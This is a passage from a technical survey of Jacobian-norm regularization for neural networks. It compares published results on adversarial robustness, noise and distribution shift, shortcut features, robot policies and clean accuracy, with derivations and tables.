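A year later, Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Ensembles Improve Robustness Trade-offs to Adversarial Attacks*, combined the penalty with ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. Their argument is that averaging shrinks the part of the Jacobian on which the networks disagree. Suppose that every entry of every network's Jacobian has mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, all independent. Then the expected squared norm for an average of $M$ networks is

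$$Cd\left(\mu^2 + \frac{s^2}{M}\right)$$

instead of $Cd(\mu^2+s^2)$. Unlike rescaling the logits, this need not reduce the gap between classes, as long as the networks agree on the answer. The assumption of independence is doubtful, however, because networks trained on similar data may learn similar slopes.

Co and colleagues tested LeNet with $\lambda$ between 0 and 2. They generated universal perturbations from 50 random seeds and kept the most damaging one at each of four L∞ limits from 0.10 to 0.25. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the attacked columns are averages over the four limits. For each type of training, it shows the setting with the highest mean of clean and attacked accuracy.

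| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1 | 31.9 | 90.8 | 12.1 |
| Ensemble only | 98.1 | 42.8 | 91.2 | 12.7 |
| Jacobian penalty only | 98.4 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 31.2 |
| Both | 97.8 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 43.2 |

The penalty alone, with $\lambda$ at 0.05 on MNIST and 0.10 on Fashion-MNIST, more than doubled accuracy under attack. Ensembles alone barely changed it on Fashion-MNIST, so the independence assumption is probably far from true there. But combined with the penalty, ensembles added 9 points on MNIST and 12 on Fashion-MNIST, where they also recovered some of the clean accuracy lost to the penalty.

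The drop of nearly 12 points in clean accuracy is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim of maintained clean performance. It may be partly because Co and colleagues selected each setting by the mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, so a large clean loss was acceptable if the gain under attack was larger. Their comparison also doesn't include an adversarially trained network.

### How the results differ by type of attack

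Independent evidence on the plain penalty against L2 attacks is limited but favourable at short distances. Noack and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks improved from 12% to about 60% accuracy under attack at a distance of 0.31, but the better network kept only 8% at 1.25. The gain at 0.31 agrees with the work of the penalty's inventors, who found that larger changes were needed to fool penalized networks on the same dataset. Wu and Li also found a gain on MNIST with L2 changes of 0.5.

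The penalty did less well against L∞ attacks of the usual size, 8/255. In the two papers that compared the plain penalty with PGD training, four penalized CIFAR-10 networks kept 2.5% to 18% accuracy, while the PGD-trained networks in the same tests kept 25% to 57%. The undefended networks were all below 2%, so the penalty helped, but the penalized networks still misclassified most of the attacked images.

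The penalty gave large gains against universal perturbations on both datasets. These attacks are also the easiest to resist. An attacker who can change each image separately can always use the universal change, so accuracy under the best universal attack is at least as high as under the best separate attacks of the same size. High accuracy against universal attacks therefore does not imply robustness in general. Co and colleagues tested only small greyscale images.

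None of the papers compared here reports an AutoAttack score for the plain penalty, and a limited literature search found none elsewhere. Such a score could only strengthen the finding that the penalty gives little protection at L∞ 8/255. It would matter more for the gains at small distances, which were measured only with PGD and could shrink under a stronger attack.

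## Tests with noise and natural shifts in the data

Among natural perturbations, the penalty is best suited to random noise. If the noise is small, independent across input values and equally strong in each, the squared Frobenius norm of $J$ determines the average squared change in the logits. Blur, fog and a change of camera don't meet these conditions, so a small norm gives less assurance against them. In experiments, the penalty helped against noise on small images, but there is little evidence that the plain version helps against other natural changes.

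### Training with noise as a derivative penalty

An older way to make a network insensitive to noise is to add noise to its training inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that with small noise this amounts to penalizing first derivatives. (Tikhonov regularization adds to the fitting error a term that grows with the size of the solution or of its derivatives.)

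Suppose a network trains on $x+\varepsilon$ instead of $x$, where the entries of $\varepsilon$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $t$ be the vector of target outputs and $H_c$ the matrix of second derivatives of output $c$. To second order,

$$f_c(x+\varepsilon) \approx f_c(x) + J_c\,\varepsilon + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^\top H_c\,\varepsilon .$$

Put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Everything linear in $\varepsilon$ vanishes, which leaves

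$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\varepsilon)-t\|_2^2 \approx \|f(x)-t\|_2^2 + \sigma^2\|J\|_F^2 + \sigma^2\sum_c \big(f_c(x)-t_c\big)\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H_c .$$

The middle term is the Jacobian penalty, whose weight is proportional to the noise variance. In the last term, the errors $f_c(x)-t_c$ can be negative while the second derivatives are large. Bishop notes that the added terms are therefore not bounded below, so minimizing them directly causes problems.

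However, the last term nearly disappears during training. The function that minimizes squared error returns the average target for each input, so its errors at that input average to zero. Small noise moves this optimum only slightly. The argument assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to come close to the optimum. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) repeats the derivation but assumes instead that the network fits every training point. Both derivations also assume small noise and a smooth function. A ReLU network meets the smoothness condition only if the noise does not carry the input across a kink.

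Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, and then noise produces a different penalty. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, work out the expansion for noise in a network's hidden values, and the same algebra holds for input noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CE}(x+\varepsilon,y) \approx \mathrm{CE}(x,y) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(SJJ^\top\big) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\sum_c (p-e_y)_c\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H_c ,$$

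where $S = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ is the Jacobian of the softmax. The trace in the middle term equals

$$\sum_c p_c\,\|J_c\|_2^2 - \|pJ\|_2^2 ,$$

which measures how far the rows of $J$ spread around their probability-weighted average. Like the penalty on the probabilities, it ignores any slope that all the logits share and fades as the classifier grows confident. In the three-class linear example, tripling all the weights lowers the trace from 0.92 to 0.49, while the squared Frobenius norm grows ninefold. Noise training with cross-entropy is therefore only a relative of the Jacobian penalty.

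*Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) combined input noise with an explicit Jacobian penalty and reported smoother outputs with little extra computation.

Training with noise is the obvious baseline for any test of whether the penalty improves robustness to noise, since it is simple and needs no second differentiation. Gu and Rigazio found that it achieved much of the gain of their layer-wise penalty. The main noise tests of the full penalty do not include this baseline.

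### White noise on three datasets

Hoffman and colleagues trained networks on clean images and tested them on images with independent Gaussian noise added to every pixel. On MNIST, the network with the Jacobian penalty resisted the noise better than networks with weight decay, dropout or no regularizer. They plot accuracy against noise level for five training runs of each network but give no numbers in the text.

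The MNIST comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because Hoffman and colleagues tuned its weight partly on the same noise but left weight decay and dropout at standard settings. CIFAR-10 is a fairer test because they did no further tuning there. The penalty again improved resistance to noise, on both a plain convolutional network and ResNet-18.

In these tests, Hoffman and colleagues clipped every pixel to the range from 0 to 1 after adding noise, so the resulting perturbation did not quite match the noise assumed in the theory. An MNIST digit has a black background, where clipping removes all the negative noise and brightens each pixel by about $0.4\sigma$ on average. Roughly a third of the expected squared length of the background perturbation then lies in a single direction, that of uniform brightening. The penalty still helped, so its benefit does not seem to depend on noise spread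 perfectly evenly across directions.

Raising $\lambda$ generally made the networks more resistant to noise but lowered their accuracy on clean data by varying amounts. Hoffman and colleagues suggest choosing $\lambda$ according to the amount of noise expected in use. This agrees with the derivation above, in which the weight of the penalty grows with $\sigma^2$.

To their surprise, the penalty did not visibly improve robustness to noise on ImageNet, although it did help against attacks. They guessed that ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet already resists such noise without the penalty, but did not investigate further.

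Another possible explanation is that noise must be very large before it causes errors. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Hoffman and colleagues found that random noise needed a larger L2 norm to fool a network than any of their attacks. At such distances, the Jacobian at the original image predicts the network's output less accurately, so penalizing it could increase resistance to attacks but do little against noise. One training run per value of $\lambda$ is not enough to decide between these explanations.

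### Networks trained on MNIST and tested on USPS

Hoffman and colleagues also tested their MNIST networks on the 2,007 test images of USPS, another dataset of handwritten digits. They enlarged the images from 16 by 16 pixels to MNIST's 28 by 28. The table gives accuracy with 95% confidence intervals from five training runs.

| Regularizer | Accuracy on USPS |
|---|---|
| None | 80.4% ± 0.7 |
| Jacobian penalty | 81.3% ± 0.9 |
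| Dropout | 81.9% ± 1.4 |
| Weight decay | 83.3% ± 0.8 |
| All three | 85.7% ± 1.0 |

The penalty's own gain is 0.9 points, or about 18 digit images. If the runs are independent, the interval for this difference is about ±1.1 points, so the gain could be zero. Weight decay gained 2.9 points, well outside the same margin.

Combining weight decay, dropout and the Jacobian penalty gave the best result, 85.7%, but Hoffman and colleagues did not test weight decay and dropout together without the penalty, so it is unclear how much, if anything, the penalty contributed. They call the evidence preliminary.

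The ranking of the methods on USPS also does not follow the size of the Jacobian. The Jacobian penalty reduced the Frobenius norm on MNIST test images far more than weight decay did, yet weight decay generalized better to USPS. Keeping the function flat around MNIST digits is evidently not enough to ensure good generalization to digits that differ in stroke width, position and sharpness.

### Why blur, fog and new cameras are different

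Let $\delta$ be a random change to the input with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. To first order, the expected squared change in the logits is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|_2^2 = \|Jm\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(J\Sigma J^\top\big).$$

This reduces to $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$ only if the mean $m$ is zero and the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction ($\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$). Most natural perturbations violate both conditions. Fog brightens wide patches, so neighbouring pixels change together. Blur changes pixels near edges but not those in uniform areas. A new camera may alter colour and contrast similarly in every picture, which makes $m$ nonzero.

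A natural shift can change a logit much more than noise of the same L2 length. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. If a logit's gradient has length 1 and equal positive entries, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ changes the logit by about 0.1. Brightening every input value by 0.1 is a perturbation of about the same L2 length, 5.5, but it changes the logit by 5.5. The penalty is the same for every gradient of length 1, because it gives no extra weight to the directions in which real images tend to change.

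Heavy fog or a different drawing style may also move an image too far from the training examples for the Jacobian at those examples to indicate how the classifier's output will change.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test for such changes. It applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity, and networks must not train on the corrupted images. It would be a good test of the Jacobian penalty because it separates Gaussian noise, where the theory predicts a gain, from fog and motion blur, where the theory predicts a much smaller one. A limited literature search found no results for the plain penalty on ImageNet-C or on CIFAR-10-C, its counterpart for 32-by-32 images. Results on CIFAR-10-C might not show how the penalty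 performs on larger images anyway, since the ImageNet-C paper reports that robustness to these corruptions on 32-by-32 images does not predict robustness on larger ones.

*On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (2021) tested a related penalty, on the norm of a Jacobian, under larger shifts. It used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and trained networks on three of these styles before testing them on the fourth. Adding the penalty to CDANN, a method that already trains the network to represent images from different styles alike, improved accuracy on the unseen style by 3% to 5%. Both versions used CDANN, so the gain probably comes from the penalty, but the experiment does not show what the penalty achieves without CDANN.

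### A penalty aimed at shortcut features

If a shift affects some directions more than others, the penalty can weight those directions more heavily. Pal and colleagues do this for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, if slides from one hospital contain more tumours and have a distinctive stain, a classifier can learn the stain instead of the tissue.

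Their method, SITAR, works on a latent vector $z$ instead of on pixels. The vector comes from a $\beta$-VAE, an autoencoder that encourages each latent value to capture a separate factor of variation, such as colour or shape. For each latent value $j$, SITAR computes the absolute correlation $v_j$ with the label and adds noise in proportion:

$$\bar z_j = z_j + \alpha\,v_j\,e_j , \qquad e_j \sim \mathcal N(0,1).$$

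The classifier then minimizes the cross-entropy at $\bar z$ plus a consistency term, $\|f(z)-f(\bar z)\|_2^2$ times a weight. For small $\alpha$, the expected squared difference is

$$\alpha^2\sum_j v_j^2\,\Big\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\Big\|_2^2 .$$

If every $v_j$ were 1, this would be $\alpha^2$ times the squared Frobenius norm of the classifier's Jacobian with respect to $z$. Unlike the plain penalty, SITAR weights the columns of the Jacobian unequally and omits the derivative of $z$ with respect to the pixels.

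The table compares SITAR with ordinary training. In the CelebA and Waterbirds tests, the shortcut predicted the label perfectly during training. The figures for these tests are accuracies on the combination of label and shortcut that the model classified worst.

| Test | Ordinary training | SITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, colour matches 90% of training labels | 27.3% | 71.5% |
| Coloured MNIST, colour matches all training labels | 0.0% | 70.3% |
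| CelebA, blond hair (shortcut: gender) | 27.5% ± 4.3 | 58.9% ± 2.5 |
| CelebA, attractiveness (shortcut: smiling) | 15.3% ± 1.3 | 61.0% ± 1.7 |
| Waterbirds, bird type (shortcut: background) | 23.9% ± 2.1 | 31.0% ± 1.8 |
| Camelyon17, tumours in slides from new hospitals | 81.6% ± 0.6 | 83.3% ± 2.1 |

The gains on coloured digits and faces are very large. On Waterbirds, SITAR did worse than chance on the worst group, which Pal and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of isolating a whole background in a few latent values. With features from a pretrained network and a training set that included some birds on the "wrong" background, SITAR reached 87.3%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. The hospital slides are the most realistic of these tests, and the gain there is 1.6 points, which is smaller than SITAR's spread of 2.1.

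Pal and colleagues ran two ablations on the coloured digits that are relevant to the plain penalty. In the first, they gave every latent value the same amount of noise, and accuracy with reversed colours did not improve. Flattening the classifier evenly therefore did not shift it from colour to shape. In the second, they kept the targeted noise but dropped the consistency term, and SITAR did no better than ordinary training. That fits the expansion above, in which noise in the cross-entropy produces a penalty that shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident, whereas the consistency term penalizes the slopes of the logits directly.

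SITAR assumes that shortcuts correlate more strongly with the label than the features that ought to matter. The coloured digits satisfy this by construction. Their labels depend on whether the digit is below 5, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, which limits the correlation between digit and label to 0.5. When colour matches the label 90% of the time, its correlation with the label is 0.8. In a dataset where the right feature is the best predictor, SITAR would penalize that feature most. When the colours carried no information about the label, SITAR lowered ordinary test accuracy from 74.4% to 68.8%.

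### A penalty for robot policies

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, applied a derivative penalty to a vision-language-action model, which takes a written instruction and camera images and outputs the movements of a robot arm. The model had already learned from human demonstrations and was continuing to train by reinforcement learning, in which successful attempts earn a reward. To the usual loss they added

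$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big\{\|\nabla_s\log\pi(a\mid s)\|_2^2,\ G_{\max}\big\}\Big],$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ after observation $s$.

This method is more distantly related to the Jacobian penalty. In a classifier, $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ would be the cross-entropy with $a$ as the label, so the method penalizes only one gradient, as double backpropagation does, rather than the whole Jacobian. The cap $G_{\max}$ prevents huge penalties, but the penalty is constant above the cap and has zero gradient there, so the steepest cases receive no correction. To save memory, Zhang and colleagues took the derivative with respect to embeddings from the language model inside the policy instead of pixels, so the method does not penalize any amplification between the camera image and those embeddings.

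The policies were tested in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with altered camera images. The table gives success rates in percent. OpenVLA-OFT is the model before reinforcement learning, and RIPT-VLA is the same model after reinforcement learning without the penalty.

| Change to the images | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, up to 30% of the image size | 40.2 | 39.5 | 42.1 |
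| Rotation, up to 30 degrees | 75.1 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| Colour, contrast and sharpness | 95.9 | 95.1 | 95.6 |
| Hidden blocks | 95.2 | 95.0 | 95.7 |
| Blocks of random noise | 96.4 | 95.6 | 96.9 |
| Average | 80.6 | 80.8 | 82.5 |

RobustVLA's average gain over RIPT-VLA is 1.7 points, and Zhang and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated training runs. Part of the gain may not come from the derivative penalty. RobustVLA also penalizes abrupt policy changes between updates, and it starts from weights that RIPT-VLA had already trained, so it may have benefited from longer training.

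They report that removing either penalty lowered the success rate under image rotation combined with random errors in the robot's movements. Averaged over all the tasks in this combined test, RIPT-VLA succeeded 78.2% of the time. Adding both penalties, as RobustVLA does, raised this by 0.5 points to 78.7%. Also raising or lowering the training noise according to the robot's success rate added another 3.4 points, for 82.1%.

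## The effect on clean accuracy

A weak Jacobian penalty reduces clean accuracy only slightly, and often improves it when training data are scarce. A strong penalty lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and strengthening it further eventually stops increasing the fooling distance. The value of λ at which this happens depends on the dataset, the network and the number of training images, so sweeps over λ are more informative than results at one value.

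### Sweeps of λ on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Jakubovitz and Giryes varied the penalty weight and measured test accuracy and the relative fooling distance under DeepFool.

| λ | MNIST, accuracy | MNIST, distance | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.08% | 0.207 | 88.79% | 0.0121 |
| 0.001 | 99.00% | 0.222 | 88.69% | 0.0145 |
| 0.005 | 98.96% | 0.240 | 88.65% | 0.0174 |
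| 0.01 | 98.97% | 0.263 | 88.76% | 0.0180 |
| 0.02 | 98.76% | 0.289 | not run | not run |
| 0.05 | 98.62% | 0.324 | 88.73% | 0.0244 |
| 0.1 | 98.44% | 0.342 | 89.16% | 0.0269 |
| 0.2 | 97.88% | 0.342 | not run | not run |
| 0.5 | 96.92% | 0.335 | 89.16% | 0.0342 |
| 1 | 95.24% | 0.335 | 87.82% | 0.0408 |
| 2 | not run | not run | 86.30% | 0.0483 |
| 5 | not run | not run | 81.46% | 0.0460 |

On MNIST, the penalty lowers accuracy at every setting. The fooling distance peaks at λ = 0.1, where the network misclassifies 156 of the 10,000 test digits, up from 92 without the penalty. Raising λ to 1 increases the errors to 476 and slightly reduces the distance, so there is no reason to go above 0.1 on this network.

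On CIFAR-10, accuracy barely changes up to λ = 0.05 and is 0.37 points above the baseline at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the table has only one number per setting and an accuracy near 89% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 2, the distance grows by 41% while accuracy falls by 2.9 points, and a user could reasonably choose either setting. At λ = 5, distance and accuracy are both worse than at λ = 2.

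The only Jacobian penalty weight reported for CIFAR-100, λ = 0.02, lowered accuracy from 59.64% to 59.20%. The input-gradient penalty raised accuracy to 62.55% but increased fooling distance much less than the Jacobian penalty did.

### Why a strong penalty can lower both

A strong penalty shrinks the gaps between the logits along with the slopes, because logits that barely change with the input cannot differ much between images of different classes. If a gap and its slope shrink by the same factor, the first-order fooling distance stays the same. If the gap shrinks faster than the slope, the distance falls, and once the gap reaches zero the classifier misclassifies the image.

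The gap shrinks fastest on hard images. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $p - e_y$, so it is normally largest on images that the classifier gets wrong or barely right. Under a very strong penalty, all classes have nearly the same probability on every image, so easy and hard images influence training about equally. If the two kinds need different slopes, training favors the easy images because there are more of them.

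A linear classifier with two inputs, two classes and no biases shows this. Class 1 has three training points at $(3,\ 1)$ and one at $(-1,\ 1)$, and class 2 has the same points with both signs reversed. The gap between the two logits is $w\cdot x$ for some vector $w$.

As λ approaches zero, $w$ turns towards $(0,\ 1)$, and all eight points are on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance of 1. As λ grows large, $w$ turns towards the average of class 1, which is $(2,\ 1)$. The six easy points are then 3.1 from the boundary, but $(-1,\ 1)$ and its mirror image are on the wrong side, so accuracy is 75%. With the penalized loss from the first section, accuracy drops from 100% to 75% at λ ≈ 1.24.

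In this example, the average distance rises while accuracy falls, as it did on CIFAR-10 between λ = 0.5 and λ = 2. The later declines in distance in the table are small, 2% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. If misclassified images count as having a distance of zero, lost accuracy could explain both declines entirely. In that case, the images that the network still classifies correctly did not become easier to fool on average.

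### Comparison with dropout and weight decay

Hoffman and colleagues compared the penalty with other regularizers on a plain convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy in percent with 95% confidence intervals, for different numbers of training images per class.

| Regularizer | 10 images | 30 images | All 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 ± 1.3 | 26.6 ± 1.0 | 76.8 ± 0.4 |
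| Weight decay | 20.5 ± 1.0 | 26.6 ± 1.2 | 77.8 ± 0.2 |
| Dropout | 24.4 ± 1.0 | 31.4 ± 0.5 | 80.7 ± 0.4 |
| Jacobian penalty | 23.7 ± 0.8 | 30.0 ± 0.6 | 75.4 ± 0.2 |
| All three | 26.1 ± 0.6 | 33.4 ± 0.6 | 78.6 ± 0.2 |

With the full training set, the penalty lowers accuracy by 1.4 points, well beyond the confidence intervals, while dropout raises it by 3.9 points. Combining the penalty, dropout and weight decay gives accuracy 2.1 points below dropout alone. The penalty is probably the reason, since weight decay improved accuracy by itself, but no network was trained with only weight decay and dropout to confirm this.

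With 30 images per class, the same λ of 0.01 raises accuracy by 3.4 points. The training schedules also differ, because the small sets used a constant learning rate and put all the images in one batch. On the full MNIST training set, the penalty made no clear difference: accuracy was 99.0% with it and 98.9% with no regularizer. Hoffman and colleagues did not tune λ for CIFAR-10, so a lower value might have reduced accuracy less there.

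Their claim that the penalty can double the fooling distance with little loss of accuracy fits Jakubovitz and Giryes's CIFAR-10 sweep, where the distance has doubled by λ = 0.05 and accuracy drops by 0.06 points. In the MNIST sweep, however, the distance never doubles, and doubling a small distance does not protect against large attacks. Noack et al. and Lin et al. used penalties strong enough to compare with adversarial training, and their CIFAR-10 networks lost between 5 and 16 points of clean accuracy.

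### Why λ is not comparable between papers

Jakubovitz and Giryes settled on λ = 0.1 for MNIST and Hoffman and colleagues on 0.01, but the first penalty is not ten times as strong as the second. To compare them, let $B$ be the batch size and let $a$ be the root-mean-square Frobenius norm of $J$ over the batch. Jakubovitz and Giryes print a loss that adds up the cross-entropy over all examples and takes the square root of the summed squared norms. Dividing this loss by $B$ puts it on the same scale as Hoffman and colleagues' average cross-entropy. The two penalties are then

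$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt B}\,a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\lambda}{2}\,a^2 .$$

Reducing $a$ lowers the value of the first formula at a rate of $\lambda/\sqrt B$ and that of the second at a rate of $\lambda a$. With a batch of 500, a weight of 0.1 in the first formula acts like 0.0045 in the second when $a = 1$ and like 0.00045 when $a = 10$. If the program averages the cross-entropy over the batch instead of summing it, both equivalent weights are 500 times larger. The conversion is not fixed, because $a$ changes during training.

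As $J$ shrinks and $a$ approaches zero, the gradient of the squared penalty with respect to $a$ also approaches zero, while that of the square-root version stays constant. A large enough λ in the square-root version can therefore reduce $J$ to exactly zero, which makes the classifier constant around the training points.

Input scaling can change the strength of the penalty even within one paper. Hoffman and colleagues' scaling reduces the squared norm to about a tenth of its raw-pixel value on MNIST but only to a quarter on CIFAR-10, where they doubled the pixel values. The same λ therefore penalizes slopes per raw pixel 2.6 times as heavily on CIFAR-10, which may be one reason the penalty lowered accuracy there but not on MNIST. Clean accuracy at equal robustness is a better basis for comparing results between papers.

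### Gains from small training sets

Varga and colleagues trained residual networks on 200 random images per class (2,000 in total for CIFAR-10 and 20,000 for CIFAR-100). They used the random-projection estimator and averaged the results of ten runs, each with a different training set.

| Dataset | Weight decay | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | 48.27% | 50.41% |
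| CIFAR-10 | yes | 55.63% | 59.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | no | 37.81% | 41.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | 49.56% | 52.49% |

Weight decay helps more than the penalty on both datasets, but adding the penalty to weight decay raises accuracy by about 3 more points. Standard deviations across runs were up to 3 points, but with ten runs per setting, the gains over weight decay alone are at least three standard errors. On TinyImageNet, with 500 images per class, the penalty raised accuracy from 44.62% to 50.76%.

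Other regularizers can provide part of this gain. A penalty on overconfident probabilities reached 58.30% on the small CIFAR-10 set and 51.04% on the small CIFAR-100 set, about three quarters and one half of the Jacobian penalty's improvement, respectively. Varga and colleagues trained without random cropping or other data augmentation. In Sokolić and colleagues' ImageNet test, their layer-wise penalty added less than one point when augmentation was used, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary practice.

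The choice of λ also relied on 10,000 labelled validation images, five times the size of the 2,000-image CIFAR-10 training set. Someone with only 2,000 labelled images in total would have much less information for choosing λ.

With few examples, many different functions fit the training data, and the penalty favours the flatter ones, which often generalize better. As the training set grows, fewer functions fit, and the penalty increasingly removes slope needed for accurate classification. On MNIST, the best λ fell as data increased, though not perfectly smoothly, from 0.03 for training sets of 500 to 4,000 digits to 0.001 for 20,000.

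Varga and colleagues also fitted a network to 100 noisy points on a sine curve. Compared with no penalty, λ = 0.03 cut the squared error on new points to a tenth, while λ = 0.3 made it 4.5 times as large. So even with little data, the penalty helps only within a limited range of λ.

### Smaller Jacobians and better generalization

*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) is an observational study often cited in support of the penalty. Novak, Bahri and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets, varying their size, activation functions and optimizers. Most of the comparisons included only networks with 100% training accuracy. Networks with a smaller Jacobian norm on test images tended to generalize better. Training with random labels or with the full dataset in every step was associated with larger norms and worse generalization, while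 data augmentation was associated with smaller norms and better generalization.

This correlation does not show that reducing the norm improves accuracy. Altering the training images, for example, can both reduce the norm and improve accuracy without the smaller norm causing the improvement. Good generalization may also cause a small norm, because Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian of the probabilities, which shrinks as a classifier becomes confident, and a network that generalizes well is probably confident on most test images. They found that the Jacobian of the logits, which the penalty reduces, was less predictive.

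The comparison includes only networks with perfect training accuracy, so it leaves out any network that a strong penalty kept from fitting its training data.

Experiments that change the regularizer are better evidence, but the relation between the norm of $J$ and accuracy is inconsistent across them. In Hoffman and colleagues' tests on the full CIFAR-10 training set, the network with dropout had the largest norm and the highest accuracy, while the network with the Jacobian penalty had the smallest norm and the lowest accuracy. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020), which extends the observational work to convolutional networks, reports that dropout and batch normalization lower both the test loss and the output's sensitivity to random input changes. These results need not conflict, since they concern different networks and different measures of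 sensitivity, but they are a reason to measure test accuracy directly rather than infer it from the norm of $J$.

### Adding the penalty after normal training

Jakubovitz and Giryes recommend adding the Jacobian penalty only in a second training phase. On MNIST, this also gave slightly better clean accuracy than applying the penalty from the start, 98.44% compared with 98.35%. The same schedule raised accuracy from 99.25% to 99.44% with the input-gradient penalty and from 98.64% to 98.91% with the cross-Lipschitz penalty. They explain that the network first trains for accuracy alone, and the second phase then makes only a small change to a good solution.

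Accuracy was higher with the second phase in all three comparisons, but for the Jacobian penalty the difference was only nine images. The second phase may also add to the total training, and the comparison does not include a network that had this phase without a penalty. The run at λ = 0.001 in the sweep is close to such a test because the penalty is very weak. Its accuracy was 99.00%, slightly below the original 99.08%, so extra training alone probably does not explain the benefit.

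Jakubovitz and Giryes also applied the penalty at altered images and at points where the norm of $J$ was largest, but the original training images gave the best results.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* gives a more recent comparison, on CIFAR-100 with a wide residual network. It used the full training set with random flips and crops, which Varga and colleagues did not. Over three runs, accuracy was 75.5% ± 0.2 without a penalty and 75.7% ± 0.5 with the Frobenius penalty, so the penalty did not measurably reduce it.

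With the penalty, the same networks' accuracy rose from 11.7% to 13.3% under a two-step PGD attack of only 2/255 and fell from 24.4% to 23.5% under FGSM. The penalty was evidently weak enough to leave clean accuracy alone, but it also did little for robustness.

*The Matching Principle* (2026) applies an isotropic Jacobian penalty to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy on ImageNet-C corruptions of medium severity rose from 82.9% to 87.2%. But the penalized network trained for 1.2 times as many epochs, and the Frobenius norm fell by only 9%, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain. These accuracies are also for corrupted images, so they do not measure any loss of accuracy on clean ones.

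The same paper tested a Jacobian penalty on chest X-rays with a ResNet-18, using one random seed. Virtual adversarial training, which makes predictions stable under small worst-case input changes without using labels, gave higher clean accuracy than the penalty. For vision transformers, clean accuracy with and without the plain penalty still seems to be unpublished.
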